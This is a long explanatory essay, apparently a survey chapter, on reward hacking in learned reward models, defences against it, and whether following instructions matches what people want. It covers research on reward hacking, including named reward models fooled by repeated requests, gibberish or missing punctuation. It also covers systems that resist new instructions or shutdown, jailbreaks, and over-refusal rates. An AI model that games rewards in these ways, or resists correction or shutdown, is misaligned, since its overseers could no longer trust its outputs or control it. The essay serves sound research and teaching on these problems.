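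Even when a failure is visible, the discriminator learns whatever distinguishes the expert's examples from the agent's states, and that may be something other than whether the agent followed the instruction. If all the expert's photographs of set tables have the forks on the wrong side, an agent that puts them on the right side looks less like the expert. Adversarial training would then push the agent towards the mistake. In the AGILE experiments, resembling the examples was nearly the same as succeeding, because a program generated the examples without errors and sampled them from the whole range of correct boards.

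### Freezing the reward

The protection lasts only as long as the discriminator keeps training. Christiano and colleagues saw a reward model fail without continued training in their 2017 work on human preferences. They usually collected comparisons throughout training, so the reward model kept learning about the policy's latest behaviour. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had captured only part of the task, and there were no later comparisons to correct it.

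That result supports continuing to train the reward, but it only partly applies to AGILE. Each new comparison in the 2017 system came with a judgement about which clip was better, whereas AGILE labels the agent's new states as failures without checking them. Continued training therefore gives AGILE's discriminator new information about what the agent does, but not about what the instruction means.

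*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* proposes reusing a trained reward model for other policies, but a frozen model no longer gets the corrections that adversarial training provides. The frozen reward model helped in the test with immovable red squares, but the policy in that test was already trained. A policy trained from scratch would have more opportunities to find mistakes in the reward model.

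Continuing to train the discriminator in new surroundings has a different drawback. If the walls there are a different colour from those in the expert's pictures, the discriminator can reject everything the agent does because of the wall colour.

It is also unclear which version of a discriminator to freeze, because Cai and colleagues say their critic may prefer vastly different answers at different points in training. Their finished critic was still useful. When the smallest model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. But choosing one answer from 16 puts little optimization pressure on a reward. By the measure Gao and colleagues used, it moves the model only about 1.4 from its starting point, and their gold scores often declined only at much larger distances.

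### A discriminator that protects another reward

A discriminator can also make it harder to exploit a separate, fixed reward. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a network to play chords along with a live melody without knowing which notes would come next. Its main reward came from models that score how well chords fit a melody. Networks trained on this reward tended to repeat a few simple chords.

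A programmed penalty for playing the same chord more than four times in a row didn't solve the problem, perhaps because a system can avoid the penalty by alternating between two chords. One musician complained that an earlier system trained with that penalty "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

Wu and colleagues added a discriminator trained to distinguish the network's chord sequences from those in real songs. Its only input is the chords, so it can't detect whether they fit the melody. The network's reward for fit is supplemented by $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's output and is higher for more realistic chords. Monotonous chords get little of this added reward, and the reward for fit is still low for realistic chords that don't suit the melody.

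If the discriminator learns too quickly, the network can no longer raise its reward. Wu and colleagues therefore limit the updates. For the first 200 steps, they update the discriminator once for every five updates of the policy. After that, they update it only when the average realism reward over the last three policy updates is above 1. If every sequence had the same score, that would mean

$$-\log(1-D) > 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad D > 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63.$$

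A perfect imitation would get a score of 0.5 from an ideal discriminator and earn a reward of only about 0.69. Updates to the discriminator would then stop, so it would not keep learning to reject good music. If the policy later found a way to fool the frozen discriminator, the average reward would rise and the updates would start again. The rule could therefore limit both false negatives and exploitation, although Wu and colleagues introduced it to keep training stable.

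In simulated sessions, networks trained without the discriminator's reward played chords that fitted the melody but varied little. Adding the reward made the chords more varied, and they still fitted, even with melodies from a song collection the networks had not trained on. The measure of variety uses part of one of the reward models, so it is not fully independent of the training.

Twelve experienced musicians also tried the system and rated it significantly higher than the earlier system for speed of adaptation and their sense of control. These ratings don't show how much of the improvement came from the discriminator, because the earlier system had also trained on one song collection instead of three and lacked a bonus for randomness in its choices. The simulations are better evidence of the discriminator's effect, because one comparison removed only the discriminator's reward.

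### A critic as the only reward

In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, as in AGILE, the models learn the task only from the learned reward. Checking their answers to the mathematics problems with a program shows whether they really improved. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by models of three sizes, measured in billions of parameters.

| Training method | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
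| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| Best other method without the check as reward | 37.7 | 43.1 | 49.3 |
| Adversarial critic | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 |
| Programmed check as reward | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

Training against the critic clearly improved the models, though less than training on the programmed check. The results don't rule out reward hacking later in training, because Cai and colleagues tested the saved copy of each model that had done best on validation problems, which would hide any later decline.

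Poetry has no such check, so GPT-5 compared the models' poems with poems by people. It preferred the largest model's poem in 25.0% of cases, compared with 5.9% after plain fine-tuning. If GPT-5 shares some of the critic's biases, part of this improvement could come from exploiting those biases.

### Searching for exploits

A policy finds a reward model's mistakes only as a side effect of looking for more reward. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate language model to find them. Its reward comes from two reward models that score answers to a request $x$: the target $R_1$, and a second model $R_2$ that serves as a comparison. For an answer $y$, the attacker earns

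$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to an ordinary language model's answers to the same request. The constant $C$ ensures that an answer below this average always gets a lower reward than one above it. The weight $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1, so the attacker's reward is highest for answers that the target scores above average and the other model scores very low.

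Bukharin and colleagues kept answers on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each one with an ordinary answer, labeled the ordinary answer as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the reward model's training data. Then they trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

This procedure avoids the need for the human review that Leike and colleagues had in mind for models trained on attacks. But if the second model misjudges a good answer, that answer can enter the data labeled as bad. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker can also miss a mistake that both models share.

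### How far to trust the judges

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models and found a different weakness in each. Skywork (27 billion parameters) gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the request. Llama-Nemotron (70 billion) rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 (340 billion) rewarded answers without punctuation.

An attack counted as successful if the target scored the attacker's answer above an ordinary one while a judge preferred the ordinary one. The success rate depended heavily on the judge:

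| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 | 79% | 76% | 82% |

People confirmed that more than four fifths of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron succeeded, but Llama 405B confirmed fewer than half. Language models can also overestimate an attack's success. An older attack, which replaced words with synonyms to fool the Skywork model, had a success rate of 20% when judged by people, 56% when judged by DeepSeek-R1 and 2% when judged by Llama 405B. People judged only 50 examples per method, but sampling error is unlikely to explain differences this large.

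The evidence that the defence improves training relies on similar judges. Bukharin and colleagues trained language models with 8 billion parameters on attack-trained and ordinary reward models. Those trained with the attack-trained ones kept improving over their starting point for two to three times as many steps. The judges were DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and the Llama-Nemotron reward model, which the attacker had fooled with gibberish. The agreement between the three is reassuring, but human judgements of the final models would strengthen the evidence.

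In another experiment, where Llama-Nemotron provided the gold score, adversarial training raised the peak score only slightly. Its main benefit was that the score declined less afterwards. Someone who could measure true quality could have stopped at the peak with the ordinary reward model and lost little, so adversarial training is most useful when nobody can tell where the peak is.

Adversarial training also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 hours on one type of graphics processor. Adding many more than 1,000 attack examples made the final language models worse, possibly because the examples were too similar to each other.

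### Protection against one attack and against another

A defence that stops one attack may fail against others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this with several kinds of attack in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They used Llama-based reward models with 3 billion parameters for the attacks, and ones with 3 and 8 billion parameters to train policies.

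Most of their defences make small changes to an answer $y$ and penalise the reward model if the altered copy $\tilde y$ scores higher than the original. The penalty added to the usual loss has the form

$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\ R(x,\tilde y) - R(x,y)\big)^2,$$

where $w$ sets its strength. The changes include misspellings, replaced words and unrelated sentences. A combined version mixes these and also trains the model to withstand small disturbances to the numbers that represent each word. None of this requires a person to label the altered answers, because it assumes that these changes don't improve an answer.

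Tamber and colleagues attacked the models using 100 requests, each with one answer labelled better and three labelled worse. A search program edited the worse answers for up to 512 steps, trying 256 candidates at each step. The attack succeeded if an edited answer scored above the better one. In a separate attack, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the better answer and counted any rise in its score as a success. The table shows success rates, with the average number of editing steps in brackets. A failed attempt counts as 512 steps.

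| Attack | Ordinary reward model | Combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to letters and words | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Replacements chosen using the model's gradients | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Plausible words suggested by a language model | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |
| An unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The combined training made every attack harder, but an attacker with enough attempts still usually succeeded by editing an answer. Replacing words with plausible alternatives worked almost every time. Some of those successes may not reflect mistakes in the reward, because dozens of replacements can change what an answer says. Edits were counted as successes without a check that the edited answer was still worse.

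Training a model against one kind of attack, either edits or inserted sentences, often gave it little protection against the other. Training reward models against inserted sentences did help against edits, but the same training made a model for ranking search results slightly easier to fool with simple edits. A reward model's resistance to one attack is therefore weak evidence that it will resist others.

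Tamber and colleagues then trained language models on the rewards. Policies of both sizes stayed closer to their starting points when trained on the combined rewards. That could mean they had only learned less, so the quality of their answers matters too. For the 8-billion-parameter policies, Gemini 3 Flash compared answers to 1,774 requests. It rated the policy trained on the medium-strength combined reward better in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained on the ordinary reward better in 42.6%. The rest were ties. When a stronger penalty kept both policies closer to their starting points, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%.

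These differences are small but statistically significant. They depend on one language-model judge, and the differences between judges in Bukharin and colleagues' work were much larger. Tamber and colleagues also found that a reward model with stronger adversarial training predicted preferences in validation data less accurately than the ordinary one but led to a better policy. A developer who chose reward models by accuracy alone might have rejected this one.

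### Finding the hack after training

The methods described so far change the reward before or during training. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead try to infer what reward an already trained language model learned to pursue. They need the model's answers from before and after reward training, but not the original reward.

Suppose that $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_E$ the trained one. If training raised the probability of each answer exponentially with its reward, as in maximum-entropy IRL, then up to scale

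$$R(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each request } x.$$

An answer has a high inferred reward if training made it much more common. To learn $R$, Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick out the trained model's answer from five answers, where the other four come from the original model. The network is a kind of discriminator, but the examples that would normally come from an expert come from the trained model, which is the one under suspicion.

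They tested this step with five known rewards. The rank correlation between the inferred and true scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but in the results it is the maximum.) New models trained on the inferred rewards also behaved much like the originals, although many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

A *sparse autoencoder* then breaks the reward down. This is a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Because the last layer of the reward network is linear, the reward becomes a sum,

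$$\hat R(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c,$$

in which $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $\omega_i$ is its effect on the reward. Beigi and colleagues compare each feature's contribution on known hacked answers with its usual contribution. If it raises the reward on the hacked answers and its average there is more than two standard deviations above normal, they flag it. For models that had learned to write overly long answers, the method flagged 22 features, including ones for restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

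A model is repaired by training it further on a corrected reward. The four versions of the repair remove the flagged features from the reward, penalise them, cap their total contribution, or fine-tune the model on its own answers that rely on them least. Penalising the features gave some of the best results. In a test with a known gold reward, the gap between the proxy and gold scores fell from 1.86 to 0.41, while the gold score rose from 3.52 to 4.38. Overly cautious models refused 8.2% of harmless requests after the repair, down from 23.4%, and still refused 91.2% of harmful ones.

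The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so someone must already know what the hack looks like. The repaired reward also stays fixed while the model trains on it, so the model could learn to exploit other errors in it. A penalty for moving far from the starting model limits this risk.

### What each defence assumes

| Defence | Source of the bad examples | Main assumption |
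|---|---|---|
| AGILE's discriminator | The agent's recent, lower-scoring states | Failures look different from the expert's examples |
| Critic with stored answers (Cai and colleagues) | All of the model's past answers | The expert's answers are at least as good |
| Discriminator beside another reward (Wu and colleagues) | The network's own chords | Hacked output looks unlike real music |
| Trained attacker (Bukharin and colleagues) | Answers on which two reward models disagree | The second model is right about them |
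| Altered copies (Tamber and colleagues) | Random and targeted edits | The edits never improve an answer, and real exploits resemble them |
| Inferred reward (Beigi and colleagues) | Labelled cases of hacking | Someone has already recognised the hack |

Several of these defences could work together, because they fail in different circumstances. For example, a trained attacker could look for failures in an AGILE reward model before it is frozen, and a person could label what the attacker finds. Those labels would supply the information about the task that AGILE's automatic labels lack, but they would also bring back some of the human work that AGILE was meant to save.

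Another option is to have a language model judge directly whether an answer does what the instruction intended. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this for instructions with programmed checks. For example, if a user asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, a model can pass the check by putting the word "title" in the brackets. The method rewards an answer only if it passes the checks and a language model judges that it fulfils the request.

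To measure hacking, Guo and colleagues wrote trap instructions that invite such shortcuts. They kept the results out of the reward so that the model could not learn to avoid detection. Adding the judgement of intent reduced the share of traps that detected a shortcut from 14.53% to 7.60%. The traps detect only known patterns, such as copied placeholders, dummy list entries and repeated filler, so they would miss other ways of exploiting the judge.

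## Is carrying out an instruction the same as doing what a person wants?

If one of these defences worked perfectly, an agent would earn reward only when it had carried out its instruction. Reward hacking would disappear, but the agent could still do things that nobody wanted, because an instruction covers only part of what a person wants, and people sometimes ask for things they would regret getting.

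### Six aims for one request

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six aims that a designer could give an agent. They often lead to the same action, but each can lead to a different action in response to the same request. For example, someone might tell a household robot in the afternoon, "Wake me at six."

| Aim | What the agent follows | What the robot might do |
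|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person says | Sounds an alarm at six that evening |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means | Wakes them at six the next morning |
| Revealed preferences | What their behaviour shows they prefer | Lets them sleep until eight, because they have ignored the alarm all week |
| Informed preferences | What they would want if they were rational and informed | Lets them sleep, because the train they hope to catch isn't running |
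| Interests | What is good for them | Lets them sleep until noon, because they are ill |
| Values | What the agent morally ought to do | Wakes them with a lamp, because an alarm would also wake the nurse next door who works nights |

AGILE falls somewhere between following a person's instructions and following their intentions. Its reward model uses both the words of an instruction and examples of results that an expert has accepted. But it receives no information about why someone wants a result or whether that result would be good for them.

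Gabriel finds problems with all six aims. For example, an agent that followed a person's interests wouldn't help them harm themselves, but it might help them steal, since stealing can be in someone's interest. He prefers values, in the form of principles, partly because a principle can combine the other aims. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, people could direct an agent as they wished unless the result would harm someone else. Choosing values as the aim still leaves open which principles to use and who chooses them.

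### A hopeful argument

Someone impressed by AGILE's results might argue as follows:

1. An instruction picks out a set of goal states.
2. Examples of finished states show the agent which states belong to the set.
3. An agent that reaches one of those states has done what the person wants.

If all of this is true, an agent that learns from enough examples will do what people want. Bahdanau and colleagues don't claim this, but it is nearly true in GridLU, because only the blocks and the agent matter on the board, a program supplies fair examples, and nobody needs the finished shapes for anything.

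### The vase on the way

Suppose someone tells a real robot to build an L from red blocks, and a vase stands between the robot and the last block. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar case, in which a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. An agent whose reward covers only one aspect of the world may disrupt the rest for even a tiny advantage.

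AGILE's reward would give the robot more than a tiny advantage for going straight through the vase. In a thirty-step episode with a discount factor of 0.99, the robot earns a return of 17.4 if it goes through the vase and finishes the L at step 10, compared with 15.6 if it goes around the vase and finishes at step 12.

One reply is that rooms with a broken vase should not count as goal states. The instruction then means "build an L and leave the vase intact", which still describes a set of states. AGILE might learn this without being told. If broken vases appear in the agent's pictures but never in the expert's, the discriminator can reduce its loss by rejecting pictures that show them.

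However, this works only for objects that appear in the training data. Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot could cause many accidents besides breaking a vase. It might short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and a designer can't list every such accident in advance.

The reply also doesn't cover harm that leaves no trace in the final state. The robot may wake a baby while fetching the block, but a reward model that evaluates only states will score the finished L the same either way. A discriminator that evaluates whole episodes, like the one Żołna and colleagues used, could tell a noisy route from a quiet one, but then the expert has to demonstrate the whole task. So an instruction is better understood as picking out a set of acceptable *courses of events*, and a finished state shows only how one of them ends.

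### Penalties for side effects

Another reply is to keep the instruction as it is and add a general penalty for changing the world. Amodei and colleagues explain why this is difficult. If the penalty depends on how far the world has moved from its starting state, the agent has a reason to stop people from changing anything. It would be better to compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing, but doing nothing is not always safe, for example when a robot is halfway across a room with a heavy box.

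Choosing the size of the penalty is also difficult. Suppose that the robot loses $\lambda$ from its return for each object it changes. Moving the last block changes one object, and breaking the vase changes another:

| Choice | Return if the detour takes 2 extra steps | Return if it takes 10 extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Go through the vase | $17.4 - 2\lambda$ | $17.4 - 2\lambda$ |
| Go round the vase | $15.6 - \lambda$ | $8.6 - \lambda$ |
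| Leave the block where it is | 0 | 0 |

With the short detour, the robot goes round the vase for any $\lambda$ between about 1.8 and 15.6. With the long detour, no value works, because the robot avoids the vase only if $\lambda$ is above 8.7, and at those values fetching the block is no longer worth the penalty. A designer could solve this by exempting the block from the penalty, but would need to know which changes the person intended.

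Amodei and colleagues also suggest *learning* the penalty from many tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture. This may be the best answer to the vase problem, because the designer doesn't have to work out the side effects of each instruction separately.

Even a good general penalty would sometimes be wrong. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that an agent may be unable to complete some tasks without side effects. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) adds that knocking over a vase is acceptable when the agent is trying to save someone's life. To judge this, the agent has to know how much the vase matters compared with the task, and the instruction "build an L" doesn't include that information.

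### Whose "above"?

In GridLU, "above" means "immediately above". The designers chose this convention arbitrarily, and AGILE's networks learned it by inferring it from the examples the designers had chosen.

Other conventions would have been just as reasonable. On a five-by-five board, there are 20 ways to place a circle immediately above a square. If the circle can be anywhere higher in the same column, there are 50, and if it can be in any higher row, there are 250. If a user meant "in any higher row", the reward model would reject 230 of the 250 arrangements the user would accept.

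In defence of the hopeful argument, a few fair examples are enough to rule out the wrong convention. If an expert meant "in any higher row" and picked boards at random, the chance that eight examples would all show the circle immediately above the square is about one in 600 million.

People may not choose examples at random. Someone asked for a picture of a circle above a square will probably draw the circle directly above the square, even if they would accept many other arrangements. The agent then learns what a typical result looks like, and the reward model may reject unusual results the person would have accepted.

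Combining examples from several people causes the opposite problem. Suppose half of the experts accept a placement in any higher row and half insist on the cell immediately above. The dataset will then include boards that the strict experts would reject, labelled as successes. Because the experts supply only positive examples, a discriminator trained on this dataset can't learn that some users would object.

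Each user could instead supply their own examples, which would respect their conventions, but AGILE needed thousands of examples even for moderate success on the Relations task. Most people would rather adapt to the machine's convention for "above" than supply that many. But someone who asks for "tidy" may mainly want their own standard met. The examples show the agent which states count as goals according to whoever chose the examples.

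### When the instruction is the mistake

King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he got his wish. Gabriel, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, uses the story to warn against machines that take instructions too literally. But Midas arguably meant exactly what he said. He failed to consider that his food would turn to gold too, and a machine that inferred his intention perfectly might still have granted the wish.

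Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes an old computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". A programmer who got an error message could type DWIM, and the computer would try to work out the intended command. It succeeded surprisingly often. But a command like this can't help someone who typed what they meant to type but was wrong about what they needed.

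Gabriel notes that intentions can be misinformed or irrational, and that people can also intend to harm others. A person may ask a robot to open the window without knowing there is smoke outside, or ask it to read a partner's private letters. The robot arguably shouldn't carry out either instruction, even though it can reach the goal state in both cases.

Preferences are no safer as a guide. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may become reconciled to having little. An agent that learned from their choices would infer that they wanted little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly points out that clicking on a link doesn't show that the link was good for the person who clicked.

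Instructions can also conflict. If one person asks for a red circle above a blue square and another asks for the blue square above the red circle, with only one of each on the board, no state satisfies both:

$$\Gamma(c_1) \cap \Gamma(c_2) = \varnothing$$

AGILE's reward model can be used to check whether a board satisfies $c_1$ or $c_2$, but not to decide whose instruction should count. The question never arose for its agents because each episode had only one instruction. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research in general has concentrated on a single human operator.

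There is a good case for obeying an instruction even when the person is simply mistaken. People have a right to make their own mistakes, and a helper that overrules them whenever it thinks it knows better can be worse than one that obeys. If the open window lets in smoke, the person can ask the robot to shut it. People use most tools this way, and it works well as long as they can see the result in time, can undo it, and are the only ones affected. Gabriel adds that an AI system working much faster than people may have to make many decisions before anyone can correct it.

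### What behaviour leaves open

If instructions are an unreliable guide, an agent might instead infer what people want from everything they do. But many rewards fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards are consistent with a given policy when the person always acts optimally.

Suppose that the reward $R$ depends only on the state, and that $P_a(s' \mid s)$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$. Let $V(s)$ be the return the person can expect from $s$ onwards. The person's usual action $\pi(s)$ is optimal if no other action leads to better states on average:

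$$\sum_{s'} P_{\pi(s)}(s' \mid s)\,V(s') \ \geq\ \sum_{s'} P_a(s' \mid s)\,V(s') \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

A small example shows how weak this condition is. Suppose that a person can move freely between a study and a garden, and always goes to the study and stays there. The values of the two places are

$$V_{\text{study}} = \frac{R_{\text{study}}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{garden}} = R_{\text{garden}} + \gamma V_{\text{study}},$$

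and the condition $V_{\text{study}} \geq V_{\text{garden}}$ reduces to $R_{\text{study}} \geq R_{\text{garden}}$. The person may love the study and be indifferent to the garden, like the study very slightly more, or hate them both and hate the garden more. They may also not care at all. A robot that has to decide whether to move the person's desk outside while someone paints the study can't tell which is true.

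Watching the same person in other situations helps. If they still go to the study when it means a long walk in the rain, they must like it much more than the garden. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that observing optimal behaviour in enough different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity. The scale of the reward and a constant remain unknown, but they don't affect what the person prefers. Gabriel is less confident that this works in practice, because some of the situations that matter most, such as emergencies, are rare.

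### Mistake or preference?

People don't always act optimally, though, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that this creates a much harder problem. They describe a person with two components. One is a reward $R$, which represents what the person wants. The other is a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. An explanation of the policy $\pi$ is any pair for which

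$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Imagine someone who tells a robot to pour them a whisky every evening and always drinks it. At least four explanations fit:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses | What a helpful robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking is worth 1 and abstaining 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Pour the whisky |
| Drinking is worth −1 and abstaining 0 | Takes the action with the *lowest* reward | Put the bottle away |
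| Neither is worth anything | Drinks whatever the reward | Either, since it makes no difference |
| Drinking is worth 1 tonight and −3 tomorrow | Ignores tomorrow | Put the bottle away |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching the person for another year wouldn't help us choose between them. Most people would still take the first or last seriously and dismiss the other two. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward can be made to fit any policy, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the policy anyway.

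Scientists often deal with competing explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity* $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They show that this favours the wrong explanations. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, so it must contain at least about as much information as the policy does. The planner $p_\pi$, which always produces the policy $\pi$, needs hardly any more than that. In a reasonable programming language, therefore,

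$$K(p_\pi, 0) \leq K(p, R) + c$$

for every pair $(p, R)$ that fits, where $c$ is a small constant. The explanation on which the person wants nothing is thus among the simplest available.

They also argue that sensible explanations are more complex, because such explanations have to include detailed information about human error. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They support this conjecture with examples but don't prove it.

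A separate result doesn't depend on that conjecture. For any planner $p$, one can define a reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. It follows that

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. Even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, one in which the person wants exactly the opposite would be almost as simple. An agent that chose wrongly between them would work against the person as hard as it could.

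People judge each other's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which they call *normative assumptions*. Their result rules out learning what a person wants from behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone, but they hope that a few normative assumptions, together with enough data, will make it possible.

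AGILE makes an assumption of this kind, although its designers don't describe it that way. It treats every state the expert supplies as a real goal state, so it assumes that the expert makes no mistakes when choosing examples. This makes learning possible, but AGILE can't discover a consistent error, such as forks on the wrong side in every picture of a set table. Maximum-entropy IRL allows for random errors, but it still can't distinguish an error repeated every time from a preference.

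Gabriel reaches a related conclusion through philosophical argument. Facts about what people do and believe don't alone settle what anyone ought to do, because people could be mistaken. He therefore thinks no amount of data about human behaviour will solve the problem by itself. Someone still has to decide whose behaviour the agent should learn from.

### Following instructions as the safer aim

If finding out what people want is so hard, it may be wiser to build AI systems that aim only to do as they are told. Beren (2025), in *Do We Want Obedience Or Alignment*, divides opinion into two camps. One wants AI systems only to carry out human instructions, while the other wants them to have their own ethical values and refuse requests that conflict with those values.

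*Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) argues for AI systems that follow both the words and the intent of their instructions and report accurately on what they have done. These systems would not need to love humanity or be incapable of harm. The essay also argues that intelligence doesn't prevent obedience, so an obedient system could still solve problems that no person has solved.

One advantage of this aim is that it leaves more room for error. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that even minor flaws could matter in a system that pursues its own long-term goals as hard as it can. If a system that follows instructions in safe ways misunderstands "tidy the desk" and throws away a letter, its owner can give a clearer instruction next time. A system that had learned the wrong idea of a good life might treat its owner's objections as an obstacle.

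*Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* adds that people could tell such a system to stop, to be honest about its intentions and to help make its successors safer. According to the post, instruction-following is easier to achieve than alignment with human values, and developers are more likely to try it first. Most of the post, however, is about what could go wrong.

### Problems with obedience

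People may not always be able to stop an obedient system, because its training can give it a reason to avoid new instructions. Training usually rewards a system for carrying out the latest instruction, and a new instruction prevents it from finishing the old one. In AGILE, for example, an agent already in a goal state could lose ten steps of reward by switching to an instruction that takes ten steps to complete. AGILE's agents had no way to avoid a new instruction, but a more capable system might.

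*Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* suggests making the *next* instruction the system's top priority and the current one its second. But a system whose top priority is receiving future instructions has a reason to resist shutdown, since it would then receive none. The post therefore ranks obeying a shutdown command above both. It says this ranking feels like a clumsy hack, though current language models can already handle several priorities fairly well.

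The system also has to know whom to obey. The post raises the questions of how it would recognise its owner, what it should do if the owner died, and how it should handle contradictory orders from a group. Language models already have a version of this problem, because users can *jailbreak* them by wording a request so that the model ignores its restrictions. Putting more emphasis on obedience in training may make a model more likely to obey people who have no right to give it orders.

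Perfect obedience can be dangerous even when a system obeys the right person. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* acknowledges that people have sometimes protected everyone else by disobeying orders, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did, for example, when he departed from his instructions during a false nuclear alarm. A government could fill its offices with AI systems that would never disobey. The essay's remedies include keeping people involved in important decisions and requiring government systems to put the constitution and other laws before their instructions. The second remedy goes beyond obedience, since a system that refuses an illegal order is following a principle.

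Obedience also probably does not avoid the question of values. Gabriel points out that a system may need to understand a great deal about people's preferences and values just to know what an instruction means. "Do what is best for everyone" is an extreme case, but even "tidy the desk" depends on what the owner would hate to lose. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests. A reader commenting on *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* compares this to a reflex and argues that it will not be enough as the possible harms become more varied. In the reader's view, the model would have to weigh the consequences for other people, which requires understanding human values and applying them well.

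A system can use its knowledge of what people value to interpret an instruction without acting on those values itself. It can still leave the decision about what to do to the person who gave the instruction. Doing what a person intends is therefore a coherent aim, but that doesn't make it safe when the person means harm.

Developers might combine the two approaches, so that a system follows instructions within ethical limits. Gabriel's principles would work this way, and current language models already learn to follow some instructions and refuse others. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* warns that the combination could be unpredictable in a system with lasting memory, because the system could reason about its conflicting goals and settle on an interpretation that nobody trained it to adopt.

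Others see obedience as a temporary stage. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* suggests that following instructions and intentions may be a step towards alignment with values that a society has agreed on. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* expresses a similar hope, that people will use obedient systems to help work out how to build systems with good values. The people who control the obedient systems would then have to be willing to replace them with systems that could refuse their orders.

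## How can an agent infer the wishes behind an instruction?

An agent can treat an instruction as evidence about what a person wants, rather than as a full statement of it. The agent doesn't know which reward the person has in mind, but the instruction makes some candidates more likely than others. The agent acts on what it has learned so far, and because it is still uncertain, it has a reason to find out more.

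### Uncertainty about the objective

Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, describes the standard way of building AI systems: people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. He considers this unworkable outside the laboratory, because people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles instead:

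1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

An instruction is a kind of behaviour, and so is an objection or a hand reaching for the off switch.

A robot's uncertainty about its owner's wishes can affect its behavior only if it might learn more about them. Suppose a robot assigns a 60% probability to its owner wanting tea and 40% to coffee, and can never learn more. It will behave like a robot with a fixed reward of 0.6 for serving tea and 0.4 for serving coffee. Russell points out that this averaging is no longer valid if more evidence may arrive, because the robot may then do better by waiting, watching or asking. For the same reason, an uncertain robot has no incentive to stop people from switching it off, since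 someone who reaches for the switch probably knows something about their own preferences that the robot doesn't.

### A game with one hidden reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game between a human H and a robot R. Later papers call it an *assistance game*. Its formal definition is

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

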